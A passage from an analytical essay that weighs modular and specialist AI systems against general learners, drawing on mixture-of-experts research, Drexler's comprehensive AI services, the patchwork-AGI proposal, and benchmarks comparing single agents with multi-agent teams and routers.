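Rossigneux and Haroun got a similar result with small image-recognition networks. They divided a layer into blocks, let only the most active block handle each picture, and rewarded the network for using all the blocks equally. Some blocks came to handle recognisable categories such as dogs or vehicles, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. In both experiments, the network assigned each whole picture or document to one part or pool, which may explain why the divisions look more natural to people than those produced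 by routing single tokens.

A network can divide its work by subject with little loss of performance, but ordinary training does not make it do so. A general model does specialise internally, but mostly in ways that would be useless as a plan for building separate systems. This counts against the idea that general models succeed because they contain separate parts for subjects such as medicine, law and cooking.

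### Modules trained apart and then joined

Developers can also train the parts separately. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation receives a copy of a public model and trains a new expert alongside the public expert, which stays frozen. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public expert, the experts can later work together in one model. An organisation can also withdraw its expert, which removes the influence of its data from the model.

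The frozen partner was essential. In a test with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, experts trained without it averaged 38.8 after joining, barely above the public model's 36.9. Experts trained with it averaged 46.7, and a little extra training of the router raised this to 47.8.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the idea to post-training. They started from a chat model with 7 billion parameters and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They then joined the experts and trained a router on 5% of the examples. Freezing everything except the experts no longer worked well, probably because post-training changes a model's general behaviour as well as its knowledge. They therefore let the shared parts change in the later stages of training and averaged them afterwards.

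| Method | Trained apart, then joined | Trained together, limited | Trained together, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 47.8 | 46.3 (same compute, half the data) | 51.5 (same data, double the compute) |
| Morrison and colleagues | 49.1 | 47.8 (post-training only) | 50.5 (all the later training repeated) |

The two rows use different tests, but in both, separate training beats a restricted form of joint training and loses to the full form, by 3.7 points in one case and 1.4 in the other. The right comparison for Shi and colleagues depends on whether data or computing power is scarcer. They ran this comparison with only 100 questions per subtask, so a lead of 1.5 points is not very reliable. Morrison and colleagues compared a model with five experts against retrained models with the equivalent of one, which gave the separately trained model extra capacity.

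The averages also hide some losses. Morrison and colleagues' combined model matched full retraining in mathematics (56.2 against 55.9) but fell well behind in code (49.9 against 59.6). Its chat score was 38.7, compared with 48.9 for the original model and 43.2 after full retraining. Freezing the original expert did not fully preserve its abilities, perhaps because the shared parts around it had changed.

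The practical advantage of separate experts is easier maintenance. If a developer adds ten fields one at a time and retrains on everything each time, she trains on 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 fields' worth of data. With a separate expert for each field, she trains on ten fields' worth, plus a small amount for the router. A company that updates its model every month might well accept a point or two less performance in return for that saving.

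### When splitting a task saves data

There is also a theoretical argument for modules. Suppose that an answer depends on 20 yes-or-no inputs. There are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and a learner that assumes nothing about the rule has to see every one of them. Now suppose that the answer is the sum of four numbers, each of which depends on a different five inputs. Each part has only 2⁵ = 32 cases. A learner that knows the split has at most 4 × 32 = 128 numbers to find, and 125 well-chosen examples are enough to predict every answer. (Three fewer will do because adding a constant to one part and subtracting it from another changes nothing.)

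Akhilan Boopathy and his co-authors developed a more general version of this argument for neural networks in 2024. In their theory, the number of examples that a non-modular network needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the task, while for a modular network it does not depend on that number. The advantage requires several assumptions:

- The task really does split into parts, each of which depends on only a few aspects of the input.
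- The parts combine in a simple way, such as addition.
- The modular learner has the right split, or can find it.
- The other learner does not discover the same structure by itself.

If the answer also depended on whether inputs 1 and 20 matched, and these belonged to different parts, the modular learner could never learn the rule exactly, however many examples it saw.

Finding the split is hard mainly because there are so many possibilities. Even 20 inputs can form four groups of five in about 489 million ways, and the number of splits grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Checking them all might not take many more examples, since a wrong split would usually fail quickly on new cases, but it would take a lot of computing. Boopathy and his co-authors proposed a training method that looks for the split in the data and reported better results, but they tested it on tasks designed to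 be modular. Nobody knows in advance how to split a task such as advising a patient, where the best treatment for one illness may depend on another illness, the patient's job and what she is willing to put up with.

The theory does not explain the success of mixtures of experts either. It describes parts that handle different aspects of one input and all contribute to the answer, whereas a mixture of experts uses a router to pick different experts for different tokens. The measured savings come from computing less per token, not from needing fewer examples.

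### The human mind as a test case

People on both sides of the debate about AI use the human brain as evidence. Philosophers and psychologists had already argued for decades about whether the mind consists of specialised parts.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor proposed that the mind contains specialised modules that work fast, automatically and largely without access to what the person knows. For example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, so vision seems not to use that knowledge. But Fodor applied this idea only to perception and language. He thought reasoning and forming beliefs were not modular, because anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant.

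Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and argued that the whole mind consists of specialised modules. One of their reasons was that evolution can change one module without disturbing the others, so natural selection should favour modules throughout the mind (Kvalsund and Lepperød, *The Generalist Brain Module*, 2025). Morrison and colleagues make nearly the same case for separate experts, arguing that engineers can change one expert without disturbing the others.

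Some parts of the brain are clearly specialised. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) lists areas for faces, motion and colour, and argues that AI systems should copy this organisation. But a specialised area need not have started out specialised. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT reported experiments in which researchers had redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets reacted to the signals as if they were seeing light. Reading Braille activates the visual cortex in people who have been blind from an early age.

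Kvalsund and Lepperød describe two further challenges to the idea of specialised modules. Brain scans show that many regions take part in several activities, a finding known as neural reuse. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of many copies of nearly the same small column of cells. On this view a column's role depends largely on its inputs. Researchers still dispute how similar the columns are and whether they are meaningful units. Areas of the cortex are also not completely interchangeable, since the ferrets' rewired areas were less orderly than a normal visual cortex.

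The evidence best fits a cortex that has a fairly general design and specialises as it develops, within limits set by genes and wiring. A mixture of experts is similar in that its experts usually have identical designs and become different only through training.

The brain's specialised parts give some support to both sides of the debate about machines. A system can be broadly capable and have specialised parts, so finding such parts in the brain does not count against general learners. It also does not show that separately built specialists would work together as well as brain areas do, because brain areas develop in contact with one another from the start. FlexOlmo's experts did badly when trained without a common partner, which suggests that this contact may matter for machines too.

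The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers do not face. Long nerve fibres delay signals and use more energy, so there is a reason to keep related functions close together whether or not this helps learning. And if Fodor was right about reasoning, the brain offers the least evidence of specialised modules for the abilities that people most want from a general machine.

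## Systems assembled from many models and tools

Developers can also build specialised parts as separate programs that send each other messages, instead of putting them in a single network. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed that a large enough collection of such programs could do what people want from a superintelligent machine. He called this model comprehensive AI services.

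### Services that develop new services

A service is any job that an AI system does for someone, such as translating a letter or designing a circuit. Drexler treats general intelligence as a property of the whole set of services, which no single member needs to have. The set can keep growing because it includes the service of developing new services. If a hospital wanted a program for a new kind of scan, the process might go like this:

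1. One service turns the hospital's request into a specification, with the inputs, the outputs and the acceptable rate of error.
2. Others collect examples, choose a design and train a network.
3. Another tests the network, and people decide whether to accept it.
4. The network joins the set, where other services can call on it.

The program that reads the scans does not need to learn while it works, because all the learning takes place during development. Drexler thinks common definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence, and that engineers can separate the two. His model can satisfy definitions based on learning as well as those based on performance, provided people judge the set of systems as a whole rather than each one.

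How many tasks the set of programs can cover depends on how broad the development services are. If they could build programs only where data were plentiful and success was easy to measure, the set would stop growing once it covered those tasks. To build a program for any task at all, they would have to understand what hospitals, banks and film studios want, which already looks like a general ability. Drexler suggests that many specialised tools can do the development work together. He may be right, but some part of the system would still have to choose the tools for each new request.

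### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a similar question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson expected AI to improve as most technologies do, through many separate tools and pieces of knowledge that different organisations would build, sell and share. He suspected that researchers overrated architecture and that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew little. Yudkowsky expected a few insights into the design of one general learner to matter most. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have mostly the same parts, yet a fairly small difference in design lets people master fields that chimpanzees never will.

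The development of language models partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. One architecture, the transformer, now does work that Hanson expected to require many separate tools. But these models became useful only after absorbing an enormous amount of human knowledge, and several companies have stayed close in capability, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single project might quickly leave everyone else behind.

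### Integrated agents and foundation models

A common objection to Drexler's model is that one integrated agent would be more efficient. Training adjusts the parts of a single network to one another, while separately built services need shared formats and have to pass information in messages. Human approval at each step also takes time, so an owner in a hurry has a reason to let one agent plan and act by itself.

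Drexler thinks that an integrated agent would have to organise much the same functions, only less visibly. Mixture-of-experts language models are evidence against this view, because their experts divide the work in ways that no engineer would choose for a set of services.

The other main objection is that the report did not foresee foundation models, another name for base models. Drexler published it in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Sharing a base model saves money, but it also changes when tasks are automated. Suppose that a developer can spend 100 units a year. If every task needs its own model at a cost of 100, she automates one task a year. If a shared base costs 900 and each adaptation costs 1, she automates nothing for nine years and then 100 tasks in the tenth. Drexler's services would also be less independent of each other than the report suggests, because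 many would be built on the same few base models and could share their faults.

Drexler returned to the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He still thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, but admitted that the technology was very different from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought.

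He kept the main proposal. Developers still adapt general models to particular roles, and he knew of no persuasive argument that a unitary agent would be more valuable than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones. But if most of these services depend on a general model, their success is no longer evidence that specialised systems can work without one.

### A patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version of the idea. It defines AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, and argues that a network of agents with complementary skills might reach this level before any single agent does. It calls the result a patchwork AGI and describes it as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

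Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for market news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and a coordinator combines the results. No agent could have written the report alone, because each has different tools. Shared protocols already let agents find and call on one another, and Tomašev and colleagues think a better coordinator could suddenly make the network much more capable. They also think a weaker form of patchwork AGI is possible, in which agents set the objectives and people carry out narrow jobs.

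They argue partly on economic grounds that a customer will not pay for the most powerful model if a cheaper specialist does the job well enough. This is a good reason to expect many specialists, but it doesn't show that the network can do anything a single expensive model could not.

The claim about capability depends on whether the agents have different weaknesses. If each of 20 agents fails at 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, at least one agent can do almost any task. If half of each agent's failures are shared by all the agents, the whole network fails at 5% of tasks, however well it is organised. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents may be copies of one base model, which should help them to coordinate. But copies probably share most of their blind spots, so combining them may add less capability than combining different models.

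They also support the claim by citing weaknesses of individual models, such as the fact that most have a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. METR has since measured much longer horizons, and if single agents keep improving at that rate, one could cover the full range of human tasks before a patchwork does.

### How good the router has to be

The simplest router for an assembled system sends each whole task to one specialist. If the router is right a fraction *r* of the time, and specialists score *s* on their own tasks and *o* on other tasks, the system scores

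*r* · *s* + (1 − *r*) · *o*

A router sends each task to one of several specialist models, which score *s* on their own tasks and *o* on others. To match a general model that scores *g*, the router has to pick the right specialist at least (*g* − *o*)/(*s* − *o*) of the time. If *s* is 95%, *o* is 40% and *g* is 90%, the router has to be right about 91% of the time (50/55).

| General model | Specialist on its own tasks | Specialist on other tasks | Router must be right |
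|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 40% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 40% | 91% |
| 94% | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | 70% | 80% |

As the general model's scores approach the specialists', there is hardly any room for routing mistakes. In the last row, the specialists do better outside their fields, perhaps because they come from the same base model, and this makes routing much easier.

A system can also keep the general model for doubtful cases. Suppose the router recognises 60% of tasks clearly and picks the right specialist for 99% of those, while the general model handles the rest and still scores 90%. The system then scores 92.7%, which beats the general model alone. This arrangement seems the most sensible, but it does not show that specialists can replace a general learner, because it needs both.

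### What a hand-off loses

Many tasks need more than one specialised system, so the systems have to pass work to each other. Suppose a job has five steps and a general model gets each step right 97% of the time. It would finish 86% of jobs correctly. Five specialists, each right 99% of the time on its own step, would finish 95% correctly, but only if nothing goes wrong in the four hand-offs between them.

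| Reliability of each hand-off | Jobs the specialists finish correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 98% | 88% |
| 97% | 84% |
| 95% | 77% |

The break-even point is about 97.5%. Below that, the combined system does worse than the general model, even though every component is better at its own step.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such losses. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Then

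I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Someone who has *C* could always write the messages herself and then decide as the team would, so the best possible decision from *C* is at least as good as the best possible decision from *M*.

This argument assumes an ideal reader. A real model may overlook a sentence in the middle of a long document, and a second agent that reads only that page may find it. The argument also assumes that one agent can read everything. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows why this matters with an example of three fair coins. Each agent sees one coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two coins reveal nothing about the answer, but three agents that exchange messages can answer with certainty. A company whose data is held in separate departments may be in a similar position if rules prevent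 any one agent from reading all of it.

### One agent against a team

Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by its ability to solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone. That test is only fair if the single agent gets as much computing power as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest attempt at such a comparison. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were from 2025, and gave one agent and four kinds of team the same tools and instructions:

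- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the agents talk to each other.

The table gives average success rates on six kinds of task, and how far the best and worst team designs scored above or below the single agent.

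| Task | One agent | Best team | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
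| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all designs and tasks was −0.3%. Records of the runs suggest why the results differed so much. In finance, one agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on discussion.

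Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that a team stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. Their own results fit this only roughly. Single agents did almost equally well in finance and command-line work, but teams helped enormously in finance and hardly at all in command-line work. In office tasks, debate helped even though the single agent was well above the threshold. Whether the work divides naturally seems to matter at least as much as how strong the agent is. The two software tests also had only 20 problems for each combination of model and design, so individual results there could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

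Kim and colleagues report that all systems had the same number of reasoning tokens on average, but their efficiency figures imply that a centralised team used about three times as many tokens in total as a single agent. The team achieved 21.5 successes per thousand tokens and the single agent 67.7, at almost the same success rate. The extra tokens don't weaken the results where a team did worse than the single agent. Where a team did better, as in finance, they may explain part of its lead, though probably not all of a 28-point gain.

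### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela more strictly controlled how many tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. Their questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a person's birthplace and then the founder of its university. They compared one agent with five team designs, using two open models and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and averaged the results over two sets of questions.

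| Thinking tokens | One agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Teams won clearly only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The single agent's lead was largest at 1,000 tokens and had almost vanished at 10,000, so a team loses little accuracy when the token budget is large. One exception to these averages was a debating team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, which beat the single agent by 3 to 5 points on the harder questions at every budget from 500 tokens upwards. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini agent tends to stop thinking long before its budget runs out, and that prompting it to think longer closed part of the gap at most budgets.

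They also replaced some of the tokens in one open model's input text with random ones. The single agent stayed ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but at 70% a team that worked through the question in steps did better. This fits the theory, since having all the information helps a single agent only if it can interpret it.

Teams did much worse in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested six models in about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, shop and telephone customers. The team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. The three shared a limit on output tokens, which Yang and Shi based on how many a single agent used. The team scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44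 points. Without a limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The hand-offs were clearly part of the problem. When the coordinator ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. The coordinator had never had access to the descriptions of the database tools, so it often gave orders without information about how the system worked. Yang and Shi prepared a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it. Their result is therefore strong evidence about this team and a warning about careless design, but a better-designed team might lose by much less.

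### Talking compared with voting

A group of agents may do better than a single agent only because it makes several attempts, which a single model can also do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recalculated an earlier comparison of debate with voting over 14 pairings of models and tests. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion made the group less accurate.

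The vote was also far cheaper. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' previous answers, the debate costs as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1) · *K*(*K* − 1) · *r*

separate attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, this is 10 + 10 = 20 attempts. A fair opponent for the debate would thus be a vote over 20 answers, and it lost to a vote over five.

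A simple model explains how debate can make a group of agents less accurate. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 20% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10% chance of being talked out of it. If half the agents start out right, 10% of the group improves and 5% gets worse, so accuracy rises to 55%. If 80% start out right, 4% improves and 8% gets worse, so accuracy falls to 76%. With these numbers, debate lowers accuracy whenever more than two-thirds of the agents start out right. Real agents probably give way more easily to a larger majority, but the model shows why strong agents might gain less from debate than weak ones.

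Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single models given repeated attempts or a matched budget. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team had beaten a single attempt, the team's advantage disappeared when it was compared with repeated attempts. The review is a preprint by one author and includes results from Kim's and Tran's groups, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

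His own experiment included a problem in which each agent held different evidence, which is when messages should help most. The debaters did better than a vote with a smaller budget but worse than random guessing among the four choices. Holding different evidence was evidently not enough, because the agents also had to share it and use what they heard.

### Different models or the best one again

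If repeated attempts help, attempts by different models might help more, because their mistakes are less alike. The usual formula for the error variance of an average of *k* equally good estimates is

*σ*² · (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*)

where *σ*² is the variance of one estimate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that three runs of one model have a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 1 each. Their average has a variance of 0.87. Three different models of the same quality, with a correlation of 0.4, bring it down to 0.60. But if two of the three models have a variance of 2, the average has a variance of 0.98, which is worse than asking the good model three times.

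Experiments have had mixed results, roughly as expected from this arithmetic. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a combination of open models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to everyday instructions. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that, on many benchmarks, combining several answers from one strong model worked better than combining answers from different models, particularly when those models differed in quality.

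Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams of models on web research. Mixed teams under a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed debating teams scored 2.0 points higher. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested predictions of how new ventures would rank. Pooling ten runs of a weak model gave a correlation of at most about 0.55 with the actual ranking, whereas a single run of GPT-5 reached about 0.69.

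Choosing between models has more potential than averaging them. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculated that perfect selection among 21 models would produce 54% fewer errors than the best single model at the same cost. No real router can always pick the right model. Some of the paper's authors work at Martian, which sells routing software. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) found that strong methods of combining answers performed well below perfect selection, and that trained selectors added little when they had only the models' first answers. Asking the models disputed questions again in a different form gave better evidence about which model to trust.

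Some trained coordinators outperform the best model they coordinate. *TRINITY* (2025) describes one with 0.6 billion parameters, of which its developers trained fewer than 20,000. At each turn it picks a large model and gives it the original question and everything said so far, which avoids much of the information loss that summaries cause. It outperformed each individual model on four benchmarks, with output budgets that its developers had adjusted to make the comparison fair. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) reports gains of around 3% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science for a coordinator that writes instructions for other models.

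Coordination also has to be learned. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026), a coordinator for three small models first scored 61.1% on a broad knowledge test, while the best model alone scored 78.2%. The coordinator did not beat that model until the fifth round of training, when it scored 82.7%. These systems are good evidence that a team can beat each of its members. Only TRINITY's comparison used adjusted budgets, so it is the most informative about whether coordination is a better use of computing power than further attempts by the best model.

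### Would the whole be one intelligence?

An assembled system that did better than the best humans at everything people do would qualify as generally intelligent by most definitions. A thousand programs behind one interface would count as an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense. A fixed set of specialists would do badly by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, but a system that included Drexler's development services might do well.

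A system assembled from many models and tools can be compared with people without settling whether it counts as a single mind. Some might doubt that it does, since people do not usually call a hospital a superhuman doctor, even though its staff can treat more diseases than any one physician. For the comparison, it is enough that a person can give the system any task and get a result without choosing the parts or filling gaps herself. A product that passed this test would be a superhuman general intelligence in every practical sense, and Bostrom's term for it would be collective superintelligence. An economy of agents in which people still had to find the right agent and check its work would not pass, because those people would be supplying part of the generality.

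The coordinator of a system that combines specialised models seems likely to be a general learner, because it has to understand every kind of request well enough to know where to send it. That would make it harder to draw conclusions about specialists from the system's performance. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes such a product, a language model that has learned to direct a pool of other models and looks to the customer like a single model.

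The coordinator does not have to be the strongest part. Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, and TRINITY's coordinator is far smaller than the models it directs. But the workers in these experiments were general language models. The results therefore show that a modest general model can coordinate stronger ones, but provide little evidence about whether a narrow router could coordinate narrow specialists.

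Developers could test whether a system's performance comes mainly from its general coordinator or its specialists by removing one part at a time. Suppose the complete system scores 93%, the coordinator scores 90% alone, and the specialists score 60% when a simple program sorts requests by keyword instead. The coordinator would then account for most of the performance, and the specialists would be a useful addition. If the coordinator scored 60% alone and the specialists scored 90% with the keyword program, there would be much better support for the claim that the performance comes from the specialists.
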